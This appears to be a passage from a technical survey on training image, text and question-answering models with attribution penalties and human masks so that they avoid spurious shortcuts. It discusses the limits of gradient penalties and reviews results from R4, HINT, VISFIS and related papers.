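People can test an explanation written in words by checking the predictions that follow from it, even though it has no pixels to compare with a planted rule. In forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe, people see an input and an explanation and try to guess the model's answer. However, an explanation can pass this test just by giving the answer away.

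A more demanding criterion is counterfactual simulatability, the extent to which an explanation lets an observer predict what the model would answer if the input changed. An example is the network that classified a 7 as a 3 because of the grey square. If the square's shade were changed, an observer told that the shade was the reason should expect a different answer, while one told that the reason was a curve at the top right should expect the answer to remain a 3. Changing the shade and running the network again would show which prediction was right.

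Changed inputs are especially important when two features always occur together. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form in Spanish. In the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron could be detecting either doctors or men. If it detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias it wouldn't have if the neuron detected men. No training example can distinguish between these possibilities, but a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor could.

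Testing whether observers can use an explanation to predict a model's answers to changed inputs has weaknesses. Observers may predict the answers from their own knowledge of the task, so researchers need to compare them with observers who saw no explanation. A vague explanation may support so few predictions that high accuracy on them means little. And if none of the changed inputs affects the shortcut the model relies on, an explanation that omits the shortcut can still score well. Otherwise, the test is well suited to correcting models because it concerns how they will behave when a correlation no longer holds, and some researchers train language models to give explanations that pass it.

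### What attributions cannot guarantee

There are also mathematical limits on what an attribution can reveal. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output on that input and a baseline, such as the model's average output. It is linear if the attribution for a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

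The theorems also assume that the set of possible models is rich enough for a model's output near one input to vary almost independently of its output elsewhere, which is true of neural networks. Under these assumptions, someone who uses the attributions to infer how the model would respond to a change in a feature, including whether it relies on a spurious one, may do no better than random guessing.

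Suppose two models predict a patient's risk from age alone, and both give a risk of 0.8 at age 60 and an average risk of 0.5 over all patients. Any complete method with that average as its baseline must give age a score of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for a 60-year-old in both models. But the risk could rise just after 60 in one model and fall in the other, and nobody could tell from the score which model they have.

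This worst-case result doesn't show that attributions are usually uninformative, and it doesn't apply if one knows the model is simple. In a linear model, for instance, the score and the baseline together determine the slope. The theorems also don't cover plain gradients, which are not complete.

People can still test a model directly despite the theorems. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on suitably changed inputs, which can work better than a complicated attribution method. But as with any shifted test, somebody must already suspect the shortcut, and a heat map might draw their attention to it.

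### Why a test before training is not enough

Results from these tests on an ordinary network may not hold after the network is retrained with a penalty on its attributions, because the original network was not trained to produce good-looking attributions.

In ordinary training, the loss doesn't depend on the attributions, so training doesn't push them to misrepresent the model. With a penalty, training favours any change to the weights that lowers attribution on the masked features without reducing accuracy too much. The model could rely less on the shortcut, or it could keep relying on it in a way that the attribution method doesn't detect, much as the two-feature logistic regression could lower its penalty just by becoming less confident.

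In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show a similar problem with the erasure scores. They gave a text classifier a detector that recognises whether the input is an ordinary text, a rationale alone or a text with its rationale removed. The classifier handles ordinary texts as before. When the detector finds that the rationale is missing, the system gives the original label a probability of zero, and when it finds only the rationale, the system gives that label a probability of one.

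On film reviews with attention as the explanation, this trick raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89. The predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stayed the same, so the explanations were no more faithful. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the trick, up from 0.01 and well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without it.

Hsia and colleagues built this system on purpose, and their experiment doesn't show that a network would learn the same trick by itself. It does show that a model can behave differently on erased inputs than on real ones, so a score that depends on erased inputs is a poor target for optimisation. Researchers can measure faithfulness again after training, as some do for image models guided by human masks, but the result is informative only if training didn't target the same score.

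## Can a model satisfy the penalty and keep the shortcut?

If a network ignores a feature, its gradient with respect to that feature is zero everywhere. But Ross and colleagues penalize gradients only at the training examples and only for the features in the mask. Those gradients can all be tiny even though the network relies on the shortcut.

### Four ways to have a small gradient

A model can satisfy the penalty and keep the shortcut if, for example, its output saturates. Suppose a shortcut *s* equals 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the network's output is tanh(10*s*), an S-shaped function that levels off at 1 and −1. At *s* = 1 the slope is about 0.00000008, so the squared penalty is negligible even when λ₁ is 1000. But the network still relies on the shortcut, because changing *s* to −1 flips the output from 1 to −1.

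The penalty can even push training towards saturation. If the output is tanh(*ws*), the slope at *s* = 1 is 0.42 when the shortcut's weight *w* is 1, 0.14 when it is 2 and 0.0009 when it is 5. So training that starts from a weight of 1 can reduce the penalty by increasing the weight.

Log probabilities help if the flattening comes from the final conversion of scores into probabilities, but not if a unit inside the network has saturated, because the gradient still has to pass through that unit. Integrated Gradients would give the shortcut a large attribution, because its attributions add up to the change in output from a baseline input, and the output changes by 2 between *s* = −1 and *s* = 1. This requires choosing a baseline in which the shortcut has a different value than in the input being explained.

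Curvature is another problem, because a gradient can be zero at every training example and large between them. For the digits with grey squares, suppose the shade *s* takes the values 0 to 9, one for each digit, and a unit in the network computes

h(s) = s − sin(2πs) / 2π

The sine is zero at every whole number, so the unit passes on the shade unchanged. The unit's slope, 1 − cos(2π*s*), is also zero there, although it reaches 2 halfway between whole numbers. The penalty would therefore be exactly zero while the later layers used the shade to identify the digit.

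This function is contrived, but Heo and colleagues saw a milder version of it in a real network. They trained the network on points in a plane, where the horizontal position was the core feature and the vertical position was the shortcut. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary between the classes was almost vertical at the training points, as it should be, but curved elsewhere, so moving a point up or down could still change its predicted class. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

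They also proved a version of this for Gaussian processes, models that define a probability distribution over smooth functions. Even if the gradient on the shortcut is zero at every training point, the output can still change when the shortcut does, by an amount that depends on how quickly the functions can vary. A gradient penalty therefore works across the whole input space only if the model is very smooth. In practice, researchers smooth the whole network, which also makes it harder for the network to learn from the core features.

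The third gap is duplicated information. Suppose a hospital's scans show both a metal token and a printed label, and the mask covers only the token. A network that gave the token a weight of 3 can move that weight to the label. Its predictions on the training data stay the same and the penalty falls to zero. Here the gradient is accurate, because the network now ignores the token, but the mask is incomplete.

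Finally, the result depends on which output the penalty differentiates. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities using only the differences between them. Suppose the logits for two classes are 3*s* and 0. Subtracting 3*s* from both gives 0 and −3*s*, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but reduces the gradient of the first logit with respect to *s* from 3 to 0. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit never changes the probabilities, whatever the function is.

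Log probabilities are safer because a function added to every logit cancels out. If *f*ᵢ is the logit for class *i*, then log *p*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ), and the added function increases both terms equally. Penalising each logit's gradient separately would also work, since the probabilities can't change unless at least one logit does.

Log probabilities don't fix the curvature problem, though. Srinivas and Fleuret note that adding a fine ripple, ε sin(*mx*), to the loss changes it by at most ε but can change its slope by *m*ε. With ε = 0.001 and *m* = 10,000, the slope can change by 10. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) observe more generally in *Robust Attribution Regularization* that explanations can change substantially while predictions stay the same.

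### Asking how an example changes the model

Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, argue that input gradients are limited because they treat the trained model as fixed. They turn instead to influence functions, a technique from statistics that estimates how the trained model would change if one training example changed slightly. For an example with input *x* and loss *L*, in a network with weights θ, the influence on the weights is

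H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇_θ L

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the weights. Shao and colleagues replace *H*⁻¹ with the identity matrix, which leaves only ∇ₓ∇_θ*L*. This measures how a small change to each input feature would alter the weight update that the example produces. They sum it over the weights, multiply the result for each feature by that feature's input gradient, and penalise the square of the product wherever the mask marks the feature as irrelevant.

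On the digits with grey squares, an ordinary network did no better than chance on the shifted test. The new penalty corrected this in fewer passes through the data than the gradient penalty needed, although training took nine minutes instead of seven.

They also report that networks trained with the new penalty were much more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they chose the changes using influence functions, which training had suppressed in those networks. The attack may simply have worked less well on them. A fairer test would have used attacks that don't depend on the penalised quantity.

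The method may speed up training, but it doesn't close the original penalty's gaps. Its penalty is a product with the gradient as a factor, so a network with a gradient of practically zero still avoids it. This includes both the saturated network and the network that reads the shade through *h*(*s*). The method also doesn't penalize the use of a second copy of the shortcut outside the mask. It avoids the problem with logits only because it keeps the original penalty's log probabilities.

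### Changing the masked features during training

A more direct approach is to change the masked features and require the network to keep giving the right answer, without using an attribution at all. Heo and colleagues train on the loss

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + m ⊙ e), y)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, *m* is the mask and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The maximum is over all changes *e* that alter each masked feature by at most κ. It is usually impossible to compute exactly, so they try three approximations:

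- Avg-Ex adds random noise to the masked features several times and averages the losses.
- PGD-Ex searches for the most harmful change by taking repeated steps in the direction that increases the loss.
- IBP-Ex starts with the full range of values each masked feature could take and calculates, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain every possible output. It then trains on the worst combination, with the lowest logit for the correct class and the highest for the others.

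For the saturated output tanh(10*s*), the allowed change κ has to be large enough to cross the flat region. If κ is 2, an example with *s* = 1 can range from *s* = −1 to *s* = 3, so the output can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the loss is large. If κ is only 0.5, *s* never drops below 0.5, where the output is still 0.9999, and the model can keep the shortcut.

PGD-Ex has another problem here because it searches by following gradients. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in training, tanh(10) rounds to 1 and the computed slope is exactly zero, so the search has no direction to follow unless it starts from a different point.

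This approach also deals with curvature within the range it covers. Changing the shade by 1 turns one digit's shade into the next digit's, so if the network uses the shade, its answer changes and the loss rises. The choice of output isn't a problem either, since the loss depends on the probabilities. Heo and colleagues prove that the remaining change in output shrinks as training covers more of the possible changes, without requiring the whole model to be smooth.

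The approach works less well when the mask covers many features that all contain the shortcut. Suppose a linear model predicts a number from one slightly noisy core feature and several masked features that are exact copies of the answer. Training adds independent noise to each copy. If the core feature's noise has a tenth of the variance of the noise added to each copy, a formula from Heo and colleagues gives the masked features 9% of the weight with one copy and 91% with 100. Averaging 100 noisy copies removes most of the noise, so the model can still recover the shortcut.

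Their digit experiment was difficult for this reason. Half of each image was a digit and the other was a coloured block that revealed the label, and the halves randomly swapped places. Accuracy on the worst class was 10.5% with ordinary training, 46.2% with the gradient penalty, 51.4% with PGD-Ex and 47.6% with IBP-Ex. Combining PGD-Ex with the gradient penalty raised it to 95.8%.

The gradients suggest why the combination worked so well. With the gradient penalty alone, the typical gradient on the coloured half was only 0.0023, but this was still 26% of the gradient on the digit, because the penalty had flattened the network's response to the digit too. With IBP-Ex alone, the gradient on the coloured half was 6.7, but this was only 5% of the gradient on the digit.

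Ordinary networks used the background in photographs of plant leaves to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones. The gradient penalty raised worst-class accuracy from 54.8% to 68.2%, and PGD-Ex raised it to 78.5%. The test images had a constant colour in place of the background, so these figures measure accuracy when the shortcut is unavailable rather than how well the network would do in a field.

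The results for skin lesions were more mixed. Combining PGD-Ex with the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a coloured patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered accuracy on cancerous lesions from 79.6% to 70.4%. Every other method in the comparison also lowered accuracy on cancerous lesions. A network that treats the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer will catch more cancers than one that doesn't, but will also raise more false alarms.

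### Keeping the gradient small throughout a region

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, return to penalising gradients but no longer check them only at the training example. Their method, "robustly right for the right reasons", or R4, uses the loss

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

where the maximum is over all changes ξ of size at most ε. Training therefore minimises the largest gradient on the masked features that occurs anywhere within this distance of the example. Chen and colleagues had earlier used a similar loss to make attributions stable under small changes to an image, but without a mask to mark the irrelevant features.

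The argument for R4 starts from a Taylor expansion. If *d* is a change to the masked features, the output changes by approximately

∇f(x) · d + ½ dᵀ H d

where *H* is now the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the input. The ordinary gradient penalty reduces only the first term. Penalising *H* at the training example as well wouldn't be enough, because for the function *h*(*s*) above, both terms are zero at every whole number and the change comes entirely from higher-order terms. It is safer to bound the gradient everywhere in the region.

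If that bound is δ, Ghitu and colleagues conclude that the output can change by at most δε(1 + ε/2). Their proof assumes that a bound on the gradient also bounds the second derivatives, which is not true in general. A function with fine ripples can have small slopes but very large second derivatives. The conclusion still holds, because the output can change between two points by at most the distance between them times the steepest slope along the way. This gives a tighter bound of δε.

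R4 therefore closes the curvature gap within the region, and also the saturation gap if the region is large enough. For tanh(10*s) at *s* = 1, the steepest slope within a distance of 0.5 is only 0.0018, but within a distance of 1 it is 10. The formal description of the method uses the logits, so the penalty should cover all of them, not just the one for the predicted class.

This maximum is also too hard to compute exactly, so it is again approximated in three ways. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 searches for the worst change step by step. Both can miss the maximum and so underestimate it. Cert-R4 calculates guaranteed ranges for the gradients as well as the outputs, which gives an upper bound.

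For images, the paper describes these procedures as maximising how much the gradient changes within the region, but the loss contains the size of the gradient. A network whose output is 3*s* has a gradient of 3 everywhere, so the change is zero even though the network relies entirely on the shortcut. A procedure that measured only the change would also need the ordinary gradient penalty.

Ghitu and colleagues tested the method on six datasets. Three had planted shortcuts: digits with grey squares, images of skin disease with coloured patches, and film reviews that began with "spielberg" if they were positive and "jonah" if they were negative. The percentages below are for the class or group on which each network did worst, averaged over several runs:

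| Dataset | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | IBP-Ex + gradient penalty | Rand-R4 | Adv-R4 | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, planted squares | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Skin disease, planted patches | 48.4 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Film reviews, planted names | 0.1 | 64.7 | – | 74.0 | 83.0 | – |
| Skin lesions, real patches | 51.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
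| Plant leaves | 52.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

The sixth dataset was a small selection of ImageNet photographs in which people had marked the irrelevant regions. Adv-R4 matched the 99.1% accuracy of ordinary training. A score that compares the network's sensitivity to relevant and irrelevant regions rose from 48.5 to 68.5 with Adv-R4, and to 51.6 with the gradient penalty.

Ghitu and colleagues say their method, R4, makes about 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods, but the improvement varies a lot between datasets. Based on average accuracy, the best version of R4 for each dataset cuts errors by 55% on the digits but only 8% on the skin lesions, compared with the strongest alternative they tested. No single version was best on every dataset, and someone without a shifted test set wouldn't know which to choose. Rand-R4 did best on the skin lesions, but on the plants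 its average accuracy was lower than ordinary training's and its results varied widely between runs.

Cert-R4 has the strongest guarantee but is hard to scale. Its calculated ranges become looser in larger networks, and its accuracy fell quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers. The table has no Cert-R4 result for film reviews, which required BERT, a much larger language model.

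The paper also reports that masks on 20% of the training examples were enough. On the digits, Cert-R4's accuracy held as the share of examples with masks fell, and collapsed only when no examples had masks. This is encouraging, but a planted square looks much the same in every image, so masks on a few images contain most of what the network needs to learn.

The same experiments raised doubts about some earlier successes. When Ghitu and colleagues kept weight decay fixed, the methods that depended on it, including the gradient penalty, performed almost the same whatever share of the digits had masks. They suggest that weight decay may have caused much of the improvement credited to explanation penalties. This fits Heo and colleagues' finding that a gradient penalty works away from the training points only if the model is smooth.

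### Shortcuts that the mask misses

None of these repairs deals with a copy of the shortcut outside the mask. R4 can guarantee that changing the metal token on a scan barely affects the output, but if the printed label contains the same information, the network can use that instead.

But a small error in the mask doesn't always matter. When Ghitu and colleagues shrank some of the masks, R4 did almost as well as before. In the digit images, a smaller mask leaves part of the grey square uncovered, and the uncovered pixels have the same shade as the rest, so the network could in principle have read the digit from them. Enlarging the masks hurt performance most, because the penalty then also discouraged the network from using the core features.

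Information can also remain in the network after the penalty has suppressed the gradient at the input. Zhang, Williams and Toni, in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, added text tags to the corners of chest X-rays and trained deep image networks with the gradient penalty and with the influence-function penalty. With either penalty, the tags could reappear in the activations, or internal outputs, of deeper layers. That alone doesn't prove the networks used the tags.

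Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise the size of the activations themselves. Image networks of this kind preserve the rough layout of the picture from layer to layer, so they shrink the mask to fit each layer and penalise activations in the area it covers. They first enlarge the mask slightly, because each layer mixes information from neighbouring pixels.

Unlike a gradient penalty, this penalty would act on the unit that computes *h*(*s*), which has zero slope at each training example but still outputs the shade. It also needs less computation, because it doesn't require the derivative of a derivative. On ResNet-18, a common image network, training ran at 36.7 steps per second, compared with 12.5 for the gradient penalty and 38.5 with no penalty. But later layers could amplify small activations that remain. The penalty also still acts only in the area around the mask, so it wouldn't affect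 a second tag elsewhere on the X-ray.

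## Do image models become more robust when their attributions match human masks?

A network can have almost no gradient on a shortcut and still rely on it. To find out how much this matters in practice, researchers train networks with masks, then measure how well the attributions match the masks and how accurate the networks are on a shifted test set. If correcting the attributions is what makes a network robust, the two measures should improve together.

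### Better accuracy without better attributions

In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) began by assuming that image models become more robust when their attributions match human masks. Their first dataset consisted of synthetic images with one or two crosses, and the network had to tell how many there were. A small box sat in one bottom corner if there was one cross and in the other if there were two. The test images reversed the corners, so a network that relied on the box would get every answer wrong.

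The other two datasets were chest X-rays, one for detecting an enlarged heart and the other for detecting pneumonia. In the heart dataset, 90% of the training patients with the condition came from just one of the two imaging centres. In the pneumonia dataset, 90% of the positive training images had the same view (X-rays can pass through a patient front to back or back to front). Each test set reversed its dataset's correlation. For the hearts, the mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, because the centres' images differed in areas such as the shoulders. For pneumonia, experts had drawn boxes around the affected parts of the lungs.

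Viviano and colleagues compared ordinary training with five ways of using the masks:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask, so the network never sees anything informative there. The test images are complete.
- ActDiff gives the network both the complete image and the shuffled one, and penalises differences between its internal representations of the two.
- Adversarial training has the same aim, but uses a second network that tries to tell the two representations apart.
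- GradMask penalises the gradient, outside the mask, of the difference between the two classes' logits.
- The last method is the original gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

To compare an attribution map with a mask, the researchers selected the map's highest-scoring pixels, taking as many as the mask contained. They then divided the number of pixels in both the selection and the mask by the number in either, so a perfect match scores 1.

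On the synthetic images, accuracy and overlap did rise together. Masked training was an exception, since the network learned to count crosses but its attribution maps still highlighted the box. The X-rays gave these results on the shifted tests, with input gradients as the attribution:

| Training | Heart AUC | Heart overlap | Pneumonia AUC | Pneumonia overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
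| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For the hearts, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap, but masked training had the highest AUC and no better overlap than ordinary training. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 but slightly reduced the overlap. GradMask had the best overlap, but its AUC was no better than guessing. Across all the training runs on X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no positive relationship between overlap and AUC.

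The gradient penalty's poor results may be weak evidence about the method. The search for λ covered only values from 0.0001 to 10, and it selected 0.0001 for both datasets. Ross and colleagues had mostly used 1000.

Masked training can improve accuracy without improving attributions because it doesn't train the network on informative pixels outside the mask. Training doesn't reward a shortcut based on those pixels, but a filter learned from the lungs may still respond to a similar texture in the shoulder. The attribution map would then highlight the shoulder, perhaps accurately, even though the network had not learned to use the shoulder to identify the hospital.

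The masks may also have missed much of the problem. When the training data had no correlation between centre and disease, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93 on the hearts. The best method recovered less than a third of the difference between 0.70 and 0.93, so the networks were probably still using something inside the circle that differed between the two centres.

Attributions could also improve when the data had no spurious correlation. On heart images without one, GradMask raised the overlap between attributions and human masks from 0.48 to 0.55, but the AUC only rose from 0.93 to 0.94. Other methods did harm in such cases. Masked training, for example, lowered the AUC for pneumonia from 0.76 to 0.50, which is chance.

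### Shortcuts in the question

Visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a photograph, has a different kind of shortcut. A model asked what colour the bananas are can answer "yellow" without using the image. The VQA-CP dataset penalises this by changing the common answers to each type of question between training and testing. For example, the usual answer to questions about sports might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test.

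Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to make a model use the image more by training it to rely on the regions that people find important. They took their human data from an earlier study, in which people sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer a question about it. The data covered about 6% of the questions.

Their model receives a set of regions from an object detector. It gives each one an attention weight that depends on the question, then combines the weighted regions with the question to choose an answer. HINT scores each region's importance to the model by adding up the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. It then looks for pairs of regions that the model and people rank in opposite orders, and minimises

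Σ |α(r′) − α(r)| + λ × task loss

where α is a region's importance to the model and the sum covers all such pairs. Suppose people consider the bananas more important than the fruit stand behind them, but the model gives the bananas an importance of 0.1 and the stand 0.4. That pair adds 0.3 to the loss. HINT compares rankings because the two kinds of scores have different scales.

HINT, which applies a ranking loss to the model's gradients, raised accuracy on the VQA-CP test from 39.5% to 46.7%. Applying the same loss to the attention weights left accuracy at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that the layers after the attention step can ignore the image wherever the attention goes. They also hid regions one at a time and recorded how much the model's score for its answer changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients and only 0.10 with the attention weights,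 so a more faithful explanation seemed to be a better target for training. They concluded that HINT made the model right for the right reasons.

### Would any mask have worked?

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this conclusion by training with bad masks. They used HINT and a related method called SCR (self-critical reasoning), which penalises the model if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. In one version they inverted the human scores, so that training favoured the regions people had found least relevant. In two others they used random scores, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data. Ordinary training scored 40.1% on the VQA-CP test, and the others scored as follows:

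| Regions that training favoured | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant according to people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant according to people | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn on each pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The human information made no difference to accuracy. The different versions of each method also got mostly the same questions right and wrong, with about 90% agreement or more.

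Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra loss acts as regularisation, which stops the model from fitting the training data so closely. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT. In VQA-CP, the more common answer to yes-or-no questions is "no" in training and "yes" in the test. A model with a weaker bias towards "no" will therefore do better on the test even if it relies no more on the image.

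The results by question type support this. HINT raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, and SCR with random regions raised it to 74.7%. On questions answered with a number, which often require the model to find and count objects, HINT raised accuracy only from 12.0% to 13.8%.

Shrestha and colleagues then replaced the masks with a loss term that pushes the score of every possible answer, correct or not, towards zero. The model reached 48.9% on the test when this term was applied to a fixed 1% of the training data.

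Training with human masks brought the attributions somewhat closer to the human scores, but the match was still weak. The rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human scores was 0.10 after HINT with human masks, 0.05 to 0.06 after HINT with random masks, and 0.01 after ordinary training. For 70% of the questions that HINT answered correctly, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant. The experiment therefore shows that HINT's gains didn't come from better use of the image, but not what would happen if a model learned to use the right regions.

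Part of the difficulty may lie in the data. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that the features these models receive often lack the information needed to answer the question. Training then pushes the model to rely on a region that can't supply the answer. In their experiments, visual grounding methods could be much more effective when this problem was corrected.

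### A gain that depends on human masks

After these results, any claim that human masks help has to include a comparison with random ones. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, made that comparison for a method that combines four objectives with the usual loss:

- Sufficiency hides everything except the relevant regions and trains the model to give the correct answer anyway.
- Uncertainty hides the relevant regions and trains the model to give every answer the same probability.
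- Invariance penalises attribution on the irrelevant regions.
- Alignment rewards the model when its attributions are similar to the human scores.

Sufficiency and uncertainty are forms of rationale-based data augmentation, because they use the mask to change the input. Invariance and alignment are attribution penalties.

The experiments used three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes and exact masks, while GQA and VQA-HAT have photographs. For each one, Ying and colleagues grouped the questions by their opening words and split every group 80 to 20 between the ordinary and shifted data, with a random choice of which got the larger share. On VQA-HAT they left out the yes-or-no questions, which had produced most of HINT's gains. Accuracy on the shifted tests was:

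| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| HINT's ranking loss | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| Hiding random regions | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| VISFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VISFIS with random masks | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VISFIS did worse than ordinary training when its masks were random, so regularisation alone can't explain its gains. With the real masks, it also raised accuracy on the unshifted tests, for example from 71.4% to 72.8% on CLEVR-XAI, whereas a model that had only unlearned which answers were common should do worse there. The gains were smaller with LXMERT, a stronger pretrained model, whose accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test rose from 73.8% to 74.8%.

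Each objective also helped when Ying and colleagues used it alone on CLEVR-XAI. Alignment added 4.8 points to accuracy under distribution shift, sufficiency 4.1, invariance 2.1 and uncertainty 1.5, and all four together added 7.0. An attribution penalty was therefore at least as useful as data augmentation in this setting. The shortcut was in the wording of the question, so training mainly had to make the model use the image more, and alignment can do that without suppressing anything in the image.

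### When plausible explanations go with correct answers

Ying and colleagues also tested whether a model is more likely to be right when its explanation is plausible, meaning that it agrees with people's. They sorted 4 million predictions from models trained on CLEVR-XAI by how faithful the explanations were, using the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores described earlier. Among predictions with the most faithful explanations, about 90% were correct when plausibility was highest and about 12.5% when it was lowest. Among those with the least faithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy.

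Ying and colleagues suggest that masks improve accuracy by making faithful explanations more plausible. But they acknowledge that the evidence is a correlation, and an easy question could make a model more likely both to rely on the right object and to answer correctly.

The averages for whole models also don't fit this account well. Ordinary training gave a rank correlation of 0.29 between the model's attributions and the human scores, while VISFIS gave 0.23 despite its much higher accuracy. Alignment alone gave the highest correlation, 0.37, but its accuracy on shifted data was 2.2 points lower than that of VISFIS.

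Agreement with people is only one possible sign that a model has the right reasons. Ying and colleagues tried three others that measure the model's behaviour directly: its accuracy with only the relevant regions visible, its confidence with only irrelevant ones visible, and how often its answer stayed the same when they revealed some irrelevant regions alongside the relevant ones. VISFIS improved all three, and accuracy on the relevant regions alone rose from 48.8% to 76.7%.

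Right-reason scores would be most useful if they could predict how a model will do on shifted data that nobody has collected yet. To test this, Ying and colleagues repeatedly fitted a statistical model to the results of 90 trained networks and used it to predict the accuracy of 10 others on shifted data. Predictions from ordinary test accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with the true values. Adding the three right-reason scores lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.852.

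These scores therefore added no information beyond an ordinary test, at least for this kind of shift. This may be because they measure how a model responds when parts of the image disappear, while the shift changed which answers went with which questions.

### Penalising attributions compared with changing the images

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, took the four VISFIS objectives back to image classification, where the shortcut is in the picture. They placed items of clothing from a standard dataset on small photographs as backgrounds, and the network had to name the item out of ten classes. They then added one of three shortcuts:

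- a coloured square in the upper-left corner
- a background whose subject, such as a type of animal or vehicle, went with the class
- a colour cast over the whole image.

The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images but only 10% of the shifted test images, the rate expected by chance. The mask was the outline of the clothing. For the sufficiency objective, the network also trained on images of the clothing against a plain background in the dataset's average colour. For the uncertainty objective, it trained on images with a circle covering the clothing.

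They trained two architectures, a ResNet18 starting from random weights and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. For each setting, they compared five values of λ with five random starts each and measured four outcomes.

On the shifted test, the data-augmentation objectives raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and the attribution penalties by at most 1.6. Nearly all of the benefit from augmentation came from the sufficiency objective, since the uncertainty objective rarely helped. The gains were clearest for the square and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the class. Accuracy improved little when the shortcut was weak or absent, because the networks then had little to unlearn. The pattern was the same for the transformer, although it was more accurate to begin with and had less room to improve.

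Dembinsky and colleagues also tested what the networks relied on by showing them the clothing without the shortcut and the shortcut without the clothing. They subtracted accuracy on the shortcut images from accuracy on the clothing images, so a positive difference means the network does better with the clothing. Sufficiency raised this difference more reliably than any other single objective. The attribution penalties had smaller and less consistent effects.

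The ranking reversed when plausibility was measured as the share of attribution that fell on the clothing. The attribution penalties increased this share by up to 14 points on average, while sufficiency increased it only modestly. The penalties used input gradients, and their effect carried over mainly to other gradient-based explanations. It was weaker and less consistent for LIME, SHAP and the method of covering parts of the image. If the networks had largely switched to using the clothing, we would expect the change to appear in all of these methods.

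The fourth outcome was faithfulness, which the paper calls fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels from an image in steps, once starting with those that the explanation ranked highest and once with those it ranked lowest. The score is

Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³

where *n* is the number of steps. *M*ᵢ is 1 if the network still gives its original answer after *i* steps of removing the highest-ranked pixels, and 0 if it doesn't. *L*ᵢ is the same for the lowest-ranked pixels. A faithful explanation should score high, because removing the top pixels soon changes the answer while removing the bottom ones doesn't. The cubed factor gives early steps more weight. With 20 steps, the tenth counts about a sixth as much as the first.

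Changes in fidelity didn't match changes in any of the other outcomes. The attribution penalties sometimes raised fidelity for gradient-based explanations, but much less reliably than they raised plausibility. Sufficiency often lowered it in ResNet18. When the background matched the class 95% of the time, sufficiency improved accuracy on shifted data and reliance on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods.

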